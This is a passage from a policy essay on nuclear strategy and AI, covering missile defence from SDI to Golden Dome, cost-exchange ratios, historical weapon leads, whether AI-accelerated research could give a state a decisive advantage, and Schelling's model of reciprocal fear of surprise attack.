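Missile defence has a longer public history than hacking, and the main arguments about it date from the 1980s. In a speech on 23 March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". It studied lasers, particle beams and orbiting interceptors that might destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Reagan wanted the United States to depend less on the threat of retaliation, but he acknowledged in the speech that combining defences with offensive weapons could look aggressive.

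They looked aggressive to Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader. Four days later he told *Pravda* that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first, and that a shield against retaliation would disarm the Soviet Union. Soviet fear of an American attack grew later that year.

His worry made sense even if the shield could never stop a full Soviet attack, because the shield would be most useful to a side that had already attacked. Suppose an American strike destroyed, on average, 95 per cent of 1,000 Soviet missiles. A shield that could stop 50 missiles could then stop the average number of survivors, but it would barely reduce the damage if the Soviet Union fired all 1,000 first.

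Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, set out conditions for deploying a missile defence system in February 1985. The system had to be able to survive a direct attack, and it had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning extra defences had to cost less than the missiles needed to overcome them. Otherwise the Soviet Union would have an incentive to build more missiles, and the United States would pay for an arms race without becoming safer. The administration made these conditions official policy later that year.

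No design passed Nitze's test. An American Physical Society panel concluded in 1987 that researchers would need at least another decade just to learn whether the laser and beam weapons could work. A later plan, Brilliant Pebbles, would have put thousands of small interceptors in orbit. The Clinton administration ended SDI after ten years and $30 billion, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026). *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, from the Russian news site The Insider, attributes the decision to high cost, technical difficulty and too little political support.

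SDI affected diplomacy even though nobody built the shield. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to very deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory, Reagan refused, and they left without a deal. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists were advising their government that decoys and other countermeasures would defeat the shield and cost much less than building a similar one.

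### The cost-exchange ratio

Analysts express Nitze's idea as a cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of neutralising one more enemy weapon divided by what the enemy paid for it. If the ratio is above 1, the defender spends more than its rival for each weapon the rival adds.

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, a cost ratio of 10 for the defender. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival, lacking the same AI, still paid $1 million per missile, the ratio would fall to 0.1, and the defender could outbuild its rival cheaply.

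The example assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. In practice a defender might fire two in case one misses, and the rival might add decoys. The table shows how much this matters if each decoy costs $10,000 and the defence cannot tell decoys from warheads.

| Situation | Defender pays | Rival pays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $10 million interceptor per missile | $10 million | $1 million | 10 |
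| One $100,000 interceptor per missile | $100,000 | $1 million | 0.1 |
| Two $100,000 interceptors per missile | $200,000 | $1 million | 0.2 |
| The same, with nine decoys per missile | $2 million | $1.09 million | 1.8 |

With nine decoys, the defender loses most of what it gained from a hundredfold fall in price. AI could pick out the real warhead, which would bring the ratio back towards 0.2. But Winter-Levy notes that the defender would have to train such a system on data about the rival's decoys. The rival has a strong incentive to hide that data, and it can also mislead anyone observing its missile tests.

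Striking first reduces what the attacker must spend on missile defence. Suppose two warheads at $1 million each have a 95 per cent chance of destroying a missile on the ground. Each extra missile the rival builds then costs the attacker $2 million in warheads plus a 5 per cent chance of needing a $10 million interceptor, or $2.5 million on average. That is a quarter of the cost of relying on the interceptor alone. The shield still fails Nitze's test, but by a much smaller margin.

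A rich enough state can also afford to spend much more on missile defence than its rival spends on missiles. The American economy is hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, so the United States could spend ten dollars for every dollar that North Korea spent on missiles with little strain on its budget. It could not do this against China. If AI made one country far richer than its rivals, the cost ratio would matter less, whatever happened to the price of interceptors.

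### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025, President Trump revived Reagan's ambition by ordering a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including attacks by Russia and China. The programme is now called Golden Dome. The United States has only 44 ground-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and even a moderate attack would overwhelm them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. If commanders fired four at each incoming warhead, they could engage 11 warheads. If each interceptor had a 50 per cent chance of success, which is roughly the system's record in tests, the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 49 per cent.

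Those interceptors hit warheads mid-flight, after a missile has had time to release its decoys. Interceptors in orbit could hit the missile earlier, during the three to five minutes its engines burn. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the world. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes calculations by the Congressional Budget Office, which found that the United States would need 7,800 orbiting interceptors to engage ten missiles at once. Only about 20 of them would be close enough to fire, two for each missile.

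At CBO's average price of $22 million, the 780 interceptors needed to counter each of those ten missiles cost about $17 billion. Interceptors last only about five years, so the country would have to buy roughly 30,000 to keep all 7,800 in place for 20 years. If an extra enemy missile and its silo cost $100 million, the cost-exchange ratio would be about 170 before counting any replacements. To bring the ratio down to 1, the price of an interceptor would have to fall by more than 99 per cent, to about $128,000.

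Pimpale predicts a tenfold fall in costs, which would leave the ratio at 17. CBO's figures partly support him, since launch accounts for less than 5 per cent of the cost and most of the possible savings therefore lie in design and manufacture, where he expects AI to help. But if launch made up even 1 per cent of an interceptor's current price, it would cost $220,000, which is more than the break-even price for the whole interceptor.

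The ratio of 170 applies to missiles launched together from the same area. Missiles launched an hour apart would face different interceptors, so a defence like this could do better against a few scattered missiles that survived a first strike. It would do worse against a submarine that had escaped, because Russia's newest missile submarines carry 16 missiles each and China's carry 12, and a single boat that fired them in quick succession could exceed the limit of ten.

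CBO estimates the total cost of a system that broadly fits Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. It warned that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could still overwhelm the system, and that being able to "fully engage" an attack does not mean being able to "fully defeat" it (DefenseScoop, 2026). Other estimates vary enormously, mainly because of the space interceptors. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute gives a range from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

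General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says it will cost $185 billion and that CBO is not estimating what he is building. He may well be right, because he is building something much smaller than the order describes. The first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against attacks by "rogue" states and against decapitation, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. New technology, such as directed-energy weapons, is to follow by 2035. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that these are the first details of the plan the Pentagon has made public, and that the Pentagon refused CBO's requests for briefings.

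Missile defence that protects leaders from a decapitation strike can strengthen deterrence, because they are more likely to live long enough to order retaliation. Like Perimeter, it makes retaliation after such a strike more likely, without the risk of a launch that no leader ordered. But the same interceptors could also shoot down Russian or Chinese missiles that had survived an American strike, and Moscow and Beijing cannot rule this out.

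El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that Guetlein himself has said firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats cannot work in the long term. He told lawmakers, "If we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production," referring to the interceptors meant to hit missiles while their engines burn. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that he has suggested interceptors that hit missiles in the middle of their flight as an alternative. Those would again have to deal with decoys.

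Twelve companies have been competing to develop the space interceptors, and in August Guetlein said all of them had passed the first round of ground tests. But by the end of November, officials had cut five from parts of the competition for poor results in that round, according to Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX lost its place in the software contest but is still competing to build the hardware. Test flights should begin in 2027. Funding is also uncertain. The Senate's Republican leader indicated in September that an extra $18 billion for the programme was unlikely to pass, and the Democrats, who have questioned its cost and purpose, take control of Congress in January.

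### How Russia and China could respond

Russia and China called the plan deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. CBO thinks they could overwhelm the system it imagined with their existing forces, but might still build more missiles to be sure. Smaller rivals such as North Korea would have a stronger reason to add missiles or develop better countermeasures.

They could also attack the shield. A state would need to destroy only the 20 or so of the 7,800 orbiting interceptors within reach of its launch sites to gain a few minutes to fire before others moved into place. Nitze's condition that a defence must survive attack is therefore hard to meet in low orbit, where satellites follow predictable paths and several countries have tested weapons against them. But the tactic suits a state that plans its launch in advance, and a state that had just suffered a first strike might be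 unable to coordinate it.

Other responses to missile defence avoid the interceptors. Hypersonic gliders manoeuvre in flight, so a defender has trouble predicting where to aim. Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, is meant to carry a warhead across an ocean. President Putin first presented it publicly in 2018, along with other new weapons, as an answer to American missile defences, and he announced a test of it in October 2025.

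If a missile shield takes years to build, the side with the missiles has an advantage because it can watch the shield's progress and prepare. Pimpale's scenario depends on AI shortening the construction time for one side only. Even then, a rival would see thousands of satellites going into orbit and know roughly what they were for.

### Bombs that do not arrive by missile

Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that nuclear states facing such a defence might smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's country and leave them there. He argues that drug traffickers get huge quantities of drugs past the police, so a state could probably do the same with bombs, perhaps even inside drug shipments. He seems to doubt that AGI would detect every attempt.

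Winter-Levy cites Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian bombers as a precedent. Ukraine hid the drones in trucks and struck airfields, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Russia's security services failed to notice the preparations, which took more than a year. He also suggests that submarines could release uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons near important ports.

The comparison with drug smuggling understates the risk to a state. A trafficker who loses one shipment in ten can still make a profit, but losing one bomb would expose the state's whole plan and might start a war. If the police had a 10 per cent chance of intercepting each bomb, a state that smuggled in ten would have a 65 per cent chance of losing at least one. It would also have to trust small teams of agents, far from home, with weapons it normally keeps under heavy guard.

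Goldstein and Salib describe a threat that missile defence could not stop, because no weapon would have to be delivered. A weaker state could hide a large nuclear stockpile at home and threaten to detonate it there, hoping that the smoke and dust would disrupt the climate everywhere. But the state would be threatening its own people first. And in scientific models of nuclear winter, most of the smoke comes from burning cities, so explosions at a remote site might disrupt the climate much less than the state threatened.

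These alternatives make it unlikely that a shield alone could end a major power's ability to retaliate. But a state would have to put the bombs in place in peacetime, because smuggling them in after a first strike would take months and the strike might have destroyed them. A bomb hidden in Washington for retaliation could also kill the American leadership without warning, which would give the United States a new reason to fear a first strike.

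## How long a lead in a new weapon lasts, and what it buys

A defender needs time to build new submarines, tunnels, decoys and extra missiles, but an attacker also needs time to build the satellites, drones and interceptors for a first strike. A state that falls behind in technology is therefore in danger only if its rival can field a working force before the lead runs out.

### The parts of a decisive strategic advantage

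The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. He treated having such an advantage as separate from being willing to use it. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* combines the two. By its definition, an actor has the advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, and might plausibly choose to. A germ that killed 99 per cent of humanity could give this advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would never release it. Bostrom's definition is more useful for studying history, because the United States may once have had such an advantage but been unwilling to use it.

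How much power is enough to dominate the world depends on the opponents. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to do so in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, because the winner might also have to be safe from every existing and future attack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls an advantage "overwhelming" only if its holder can get its way with negligible harm to itself. A state that could defeat a nuclear power but would lose two cities doing so would have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one.

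A country that leads in developing a new weapon still has to field it, which means supplying it to units and training them to use it. If the leader needs C years to field enough of the weapon, and its rival needs D years to copy or counter it, the leader has D − C years in which to use its advantage. If a weapon takes five years to field and four to copy, its inventor never gets a period of advantage, however good the weapon is.

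### Gas, tanks and the *Dreadnought*

On 22 April 1915, German troops released about 170 tonnes of chlorine along 6.5 kilometres of front near Ypres in Belgium. The French soldiers in its path had no protection. By a modern estimate, 800 to 1,400 of them died. Thousands more fled, leaving a gap about six kilometres wide. The German infantry followed well behind the cloud, took two villages and dug in, although they might have occupied Ypres almost unopposed. Erich von Falkenhayn, the head of the German army, had wanted the attack mainly to cover the transfer of troops to the Eastern Front, so his commanders had few reserves to send through the gap.

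Within days of the German gas attack at Ypres, Allied soldiers were breathing through wet cloths, and better masks followed over the summer. On 25 September, five months after the attack, the British released their own gas at Loos. They failed to break through and lost about 59,000 men, more than twice as many as the Germans. In December the Germans tried phosgene, a deadlier gas, but the British now had gas helmets and held their line.

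Falkenhayn had little reason to risk large reserves on a weapon that no army had tried on that scale. By the time he knew it worked, his enemies knew about it too. Any commander with a secret weapon faces the same problem if he can test it properly only by using it.

Britain first used tanks on the Somme on 15 September 1916. It had 49 ready, and about a third broke down or got stuck before the attack began. The rest helped capture some ground, and critics later complained that the British commander, Douglas Haig, had revealed the secret for very little gain. Fourteen months later, near Cambrai, the British attacked with more than 370 fighting tanks and advanced up to eight kilometres in a day. By that evening 179 tanks were out of action, most because they had broken down or got stuck. The Germans counter-attacked ten days later and retook most of the ground.

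Germany built only about 20 tanks of its own during the war and first sent them into action in March 1918. Britain and France therefore kept their lead until the end, but it helped them much less than one would expect from the number of tanks on each side. German troops had found cheaper ways to stop tanks than building their own, including armour-piercing bullets, wider trenches and field guns that fired straight at the tanks.

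HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship that entered service in December 1906, was faster than most battleships and had ten 12-inch guns when most had four heavy guns. On paper it outclassed every other warship, but Britain had only one. Japan and the United States had approved similar ships before Britain laid its keel, and Germany had one in service in 1909, less than three years after the *Dreadnought*. Newer designs outclassed the *Dreadnought* within five years.

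Critics said that by building the *Dreadnought*, Britain had made older battleships obsolete and thrown away its large lead in them. Defenders of the decision replied that other navies would have built such ships anyway, so Britain did well to start first. The dates mostly support the defenders. Britain also had a more lasting advantage in its shipyards, which had finished the *Dreadnought* in about 14 months. In 1909 Britain had 12 modern capital ships built or under construction to Germany's ten, but after its 1910 programme it led by 22 to 13. This superiority allowed the Royal Navy to keep the German fleet in the North Sea during the First World War, but not to destroy it. The one great battle between them, at Jutland in 1916, was indecisive.

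### What the losers lacked at Omdurman and in the Gulf

Some technological leads have produced one-sided victories. On 2 September 1898, outside Omdurman in Sudan, about 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops under Herbert Kitchener fought some 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state. By noon more than 10,000 Mahdists were dead, and Kitchener had lost about 50 men. His army had magazine rifles, modern artillery, Maxim machine guns and gunboats on the Nile.

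The Maxim gun was by then about 14 years old, and any European army could buy it. It gave Britain no lead over Germany, and in 1914 machine guns on both sides helped bring the armies to a standstill. The Mahdists had thousands of rifles, many of them captured, but they had no industry that could make modern weapons and few ways to import them. They also charged across open ground in daylight. Kitchener had taken more than two years to reach them, building a railway across the desert to carry his supplies, but the Mahdists could not use that time to catch up. By contrast, Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, was able to buy modern rifles and artillery abroad, and in 1896 his army destroyed an Italian force at Adwa.

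Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can achieve. In *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he notes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 people. Estimates of the Iraqi dead vary widely, but the result was clearly lopsided. Aschenbrenner attributes it to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and better tank sights.

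Technology was only part of the reason. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions and a failure to post lookouts, let the coalition make full use of its better equipment. Iraq also allowed the coalition more than five months to assemble its forces in Saudi Arabia, and the coalition bombed for over five weeks before its main ground attack. A nuclear power that saw such a build-up would put its own forces on alert.

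Iraq could not retaliate strongly enough to deter the coalition. It fired about 90 Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, despite the coalition's hunt for the launchers. If even a few of those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the same technological lead would have helped the coalition far less. Aschenbrenner's other example has a similar weakness. He recalls that Israel and its partners intercepted "99%" of about 300 Iranian missiles in 2024, but more than half of them were slow drones, and Iran had given plenty of warning. Even with a 99 per cent interception rate, three out of 300 nuclear warheads would get through.

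### The American monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, from 1945 to August 1949. The table shows how few it had for most of that time. The US government later declassified the American figures, and the Soviet figures are independent estimates.

| End of year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
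| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | about 120 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | about 200 |
| 1961 | about 22,000 | about 2,500 |

The early bombs were also hard to use. A trained team needed about two days to assemble one, and in 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

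If the committee was right, the United States did not yet have a force that could win a war when its monopoly on the bomb ended. Its advantage was much larger in the early 1950s, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb but before it could deliver many to American cities. The United States had taken longer to build bombs and bombers in quantity than the Soviet Union took to copy the bomb, and the Soviet Union then faced the same delay in building its own force.

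The monopoly did not give the United States much power to coerce the Soviet Union either. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though they were not among the few that could carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept up the blockade for almost 11 months and gave up only after an airlift had defeated it. The bomb may have deterred him from attacking Western Europe, but historians cannot show that he wanted to.

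A few Americans wanted to fight while the lead lasted. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. The administration disowned the speech. Days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Pimpale quotes Eisenhower's objection to preventive war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." He says the idea never got further than a strategy exercise.

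### The first-strike study of 1961

The best opportunity for a disarming strike may have come in 1961, when the United States had about nine times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles and perhaps 150 long-range bombers, most of them not on alert. That summer Khrushchev was again threatening to force the Western powers out of Berlin. The American war plan called for an attack that would have killed more than half the Soviet population. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, looked for a smaller option.

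In a memorandum of 5 September 1961, Kaysen proposed sending about 55 bombers, flying low to avoid radar, against 88 aim points at Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. He thought the attack had a fair chance of success and might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, but he warned that any Soviet weapons that survived could kill millions of Americans. His caution was reasonable, because even with a 99 per cent chance of hitting each aim point, independently of the others, the bombers would have had only a 41 per cent chance of hitting all 88.

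The plan also left Europe exposed to a few hundred Soviet medium-range missiles, which could not reach the United States but could destroy its allies' cities. Ted Sorensen, one of Kennedy's closest advisers, reportedly called Kaysen crazy. Kennedy asked his commanders hard questions about a surprise attack, as Lieber and Press describe, but he never ordered one.

### Why the United States held back

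A shortage of bombs plausibly explains this restraint up to 1949, but by 1955 the United States had over 2,400 warheads and still did not attack.

Another reason is that the Soviet army was strong enough after 1945 to overrun much of Western Europe, so if the United States had attacked Soviet cities, it might have lost the allies it was trying to protect. This threat outlasted the shortage of bombs. It weakened somewhat once the United States had nuclear weapons to use against advancing troops, though many of those weapons would have exploded on allied soil.

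Moral restraint probably mattered too, though Truman and Eisenhower objected much more to starting a nuclear war than to fighting one. Truman thought of the bomb as a weapon that killed women and children, and he kept it under civilian control. But both presidents let their commanders plan attacks that would kill millions, to be launched if the Soviet Union started a war.

By the late 1950s, the main obstacle to an American first strike was the chance that some Soviet weapons would survive and reach their targets. That risk can't explain American restraint in the 1940s, when the Soviet Union had nothing to retaliate with. None of these reasons covers the whole period, but at least one was strong in every year. American leaders also believed they could contain the Soviet Union without a war, so they had little to gain by risking one.

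This record is only partly reassuring about AI. Suppose a state could disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons while killing few people, and the rival had no army threatening the state's allies. Most of the reasons that restrained Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy would be absent, and restraint would depend on the leaders' scruples about starting a war at all.

### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

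*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the argument for a quick and lasting lead as the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI systems at some point do most of the work of AI research, so progress no longer depends on the supply of human experts. Better systems then produce still better ones, and whoever reaches this point first pulls further ahead. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, which eventually allow it to neutralise its opponents quickly and cheaply.

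Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, which is the gap he sees between the two sides in the Gulf War. He also thinks it "plausible" that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI improves very rapidly. He was raising money at the time for an investment fund based on his thesis, according to a response in Lawfare, an American website on law and national security. That gave him a financial interest in the conclusion, though it does not make the conclusion wrong.

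A leader that does research at ten times the normal speed for six months makes five years of progress. A rival working at normal speed makes half a year of progress in that time, so the leader's lead grows by four and a half years.

If the rival then gets equally good AI, it will also work ten times faster, and will reach the leader's six-month position about five and a half months after the leader did. The leader will have moved on by then, so the gap will stay at four and a half years of progress. But the leader still has only months of calendar time to build, test and deploy anything before its rival knows how to do the same.

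Five years of progress is also not obviously enough. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and the Gulf War lead was at least four times as large. Much depends on whether AI improves smoothly or in jumps, as *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper was written by OpenAI employees, who interviewed senior American security officials for it. In one of its examples, an enemy sets a trap that becomes visible only ten moves ahead. A military planner that can look nine moves ahead will miss it, while one that can look eleven moves ahead may avoid it. A small lead could then make a large difference, but only in contests with such a threshold.

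### Factories, testing and training

The five-year figure assumes AI speeds up every part of the work, but experiments, flight tests and construction may stay slow. The table shows what happens if some work continues at normal speed.

| Share of work at normal speed | Overall speed-up if AI does the rest ten times faster | Progress in six months | Progress in six months if the rest takes no time |
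|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 years | no limit |
| 10% | 5.3 | 2.6 years | 5 years |
| 20% | 3.6 | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 40% | 2.2 | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

If AI cannot shorten the work that takes up 40 per cent of a weapons programme's time, even an infinitely clever system could make at most 15 months of ordinary progress in six months. Simulation may reduce the need for tests, so that share could shrink. But the owner of an untested weapon would still not know whether it would work well enough to plan an offensive around, as Falkenhayn did not know with chlorine gas at Ypres in 1915.

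Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve robotics as well, and so to build weapons factories. He suggests economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year. An economy growing by 30 per cent a year would be nearly 14 times as large after a decade, but only 14 per cent larger after six months. Robot factories might therefore support his claim about a lead of several years, but not the one about a lead of months.

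For a lead of months, he relies on weapons that need less industry: superhuman hacking, limited drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, and engineered diseases. Hacking is the most plausible of these, because an attacker can copy software instantly. But a cyber attack on a nuclear command network would mostly give the attacker time for a physical attack, and submarines could still fire later. A disease would spread too slowly to disarm anyone, and threatening leaders with drones might start a war when the attacker hoped to win without one.

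Aschenbrenner also imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that would sneak into a rival's territory and sabotage its nuclear forces. To build just one million in six months, the leading country would have to make about 5,500 a day, and it would then have to get them across the border and into position unnoticed. Delaney thinks such drones might block some missile launches but would probably miss enough missiles to leave dozens of warheads usable.

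Armed forces can take longer to learn to use a new weapon than factories take to make it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared a force that cannot do so to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The British had tanks for more than a year before they used them in large numbers with a suitable plan. AI might help write such a plan, but soldiers would still have to practise it and commanders would have to trust it. Armed forces made up largely of machines would need less training, but a country would first have to build the machines.

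### A century of research on finding submarines

Pruet and colleagues use submarines to illustrate the possible scale of the change. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the science would have advanced by a century, reaching the point otherwise expected in about 2130. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines, and the last should still be in service in the 2080s. Before that boat first deployed, the science of detecting submarines would already be about 50 years ahead of what its designers would have expected at the end of its life.

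The example shows that long-lived weapons are badly suited to a period of rapid research. Pruet and colleagues present it as a scenario, not a forecast, and the tenfold speed-up is an assumption. A country that learned how to build a sensor would also still have to produce thousands of them and deploy them at sea.

Physics limits what a century of research can achieve, for example in detecting submarines. One method that the paper discusses detects the slight disturbance that a submarine's steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field. New superconducting materials could make the detectors far more sensitive and easier to deploy, and AI may help to find such materials, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper was written. Detectors today work within several hundred metres. Because the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, making them a thousand times more sensitive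 would extend their range only tenfold, to several kilometres at best. A navy would still need a great many detectors to cover an ocean.

### Copying and theft

A rival does not have to repeat all the leader's work. It can learn from published research, hire people, study products on sale or steal the design. Soviet spies in the American bomb project probably saved their country a year or two, by most estimates, but the Soviet Union still had to do the slow industrial work of mining uranium and building reactors.

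An AI model is easier to steal than a bomb factory because it can be copied as a computer file. The file contains the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, so a thief who copies it gets the finished system. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their key methods. He warned that China might even steal the weights of a system able to do AI research and use it to take the lead. His argument therefore implies that the leader might gain a decisive advantage if it guards its weights, but may not keep a lead at all if its security is as poor as he describes.

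A thief would still need enough computing power to run a stolen model. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might leave it behind even if it had the same models as the United States. With a tenth of America's chips, it could run about a tenth as many copies. Its research might be less than ten times slower, because extra researchers tend to duplicate each other's work. If research speed grew with the square root of the number of copies, for example, China would work at about a third of the American pace. In that case theft would reduce the American lead, but the lead would then grow again because China had fewer chips.

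Pimpale gives two further reasons to expect a smaller lead. Present AI systems need long training runs, so he expects any leap in ability to take months or years, with several projects improving at once. When Bostrom wrote, many people imagined an AI that could rewrite its own program in hours and leave every competitor behind. Pimpale also expects the first dangerous weapons to be ones people already foresee. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one. If Pimpale is right, a worried state can begin work on countermeasures before its rival has the weapon.

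### Evidence on research speed and followers

How much AI already speeds up AI research is hard to establish. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there were very few measurements of AI's effect on science in general and no sound way to project it. The opinions they report vary widely. Some fear that AI could slow science down by letting researchers make good predictions from wrong theories, while Microsoft's chief executive wants 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials within 25. They thought the case that AI will substantially advance science was getting stronger.

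Companies' figures on how much code AI writes are only a rough guide to how much it speeds up research. If programming takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project and AI makes it five times faster, the whole project goes only about one and a half times as fast. Researchers may then have to wait for computing time to run their experiments. Programmers' own impressions can also mislead. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but thought the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date, but claims about speed still need independent measurement.

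The evidence is better on how fast the systems themselves are improving. METR estimates how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it would take a human. Amadori and colleagues cite its early 2025 finding that this length doubled about every seven months. In more recent estimates, the doubling time is three or four months. This trend does not show how much of the improvement came from AI doing research, since companies were also spending far more on chips and staff.

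Followers in AI have so far stayed fairly close to the leaders. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. DeepSeek released R1 only about four months after OpenAI previewed its comparable model. Pruet and colleagues find that only a few countries produce the most advanced models, although many groups are not far behind. They also point out that models have tended to improve at mathematics, programming and writing at the same time. If that continues, the first group to pass one important threshold will probably also be the first to pass many other thresholds.

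A follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in capability grows. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a follower seven months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader's. If it doubles every four months, the same follower can handle tasks only about 30 per cent as long. Delaney therefore argues that the gap in capability matters more than who first reaches some threshold.

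In an investor presentation that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those cycles have barely begun, so it is too early to tell whether the prediction was right. Anthropic was also seeking investment, which gave it an incentive to make this claim.

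## Fear of being struck first

A lead in weapons can cause a war even if the stronger side never means to use it. The weaker side may attack because it expects to be attacked, and the stronger side may attack first because it foresees this. The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed this danger in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for RAND, and in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both men would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

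### Schelling's model

Suppose two nuclear powers in a crisis each score the possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Own side waits | 0 | −100 |
| Own side strikes | −30 | −65 |

Let q be the chance that the rival strikes. The average loss is 100q from waiting and 30(1 − q) + 65q from striking, so striking is better if q is more than 30/65, or about 46 per cent. If a new technology improves the result of a first strike to −10 and that of a simultaneous exchange to −55, the threshold falls to 10/55, or about 18 per cent.

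Peace is still the best outcome for both sides, so two governments that trusted each other completely would never fight. Schelling therefore adds a fixed chance that each side will attack when it should not, whether through accident, irrationality or aims that its rival has misjudged. Suppose this chance is 20 per cent for both sides, and both know it. With the old weapons, that is below the threshold, so neither side chooses to strike and fear adds nothing to the original risk. The new weapons lower the threshold to less than 20 per cent, so both sides strike and war becomes certain.

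The same thing happens if only one side gets the new weapon. That side now prefers to strike, and its rival, expecting this, has a strong reason to strike first.

In this version of the model, fear either makes no difference or causes war at once. Schelling gets the step-by-step growth of fear that many people picture by assuming that people shoot out of nervousness rather than calculation. For example, suppose each man starts with a 5 per cent chance of shooting and adds four-fifths of the chance he sees in the other. The two chances rise together from 5 per cent to 9, then to 12, and eventually settle at 25. A 25 per cent chance of being shot at would justify a first strike with the new weapons but not with the old ones.

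A calm government can get into a similar spiral through its warning system. The system's operators may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an aircraft. If the government becomes more worried, it will demand less evidence before retaliating, which makes it more likely to start a war over a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and may demand less evidence too.

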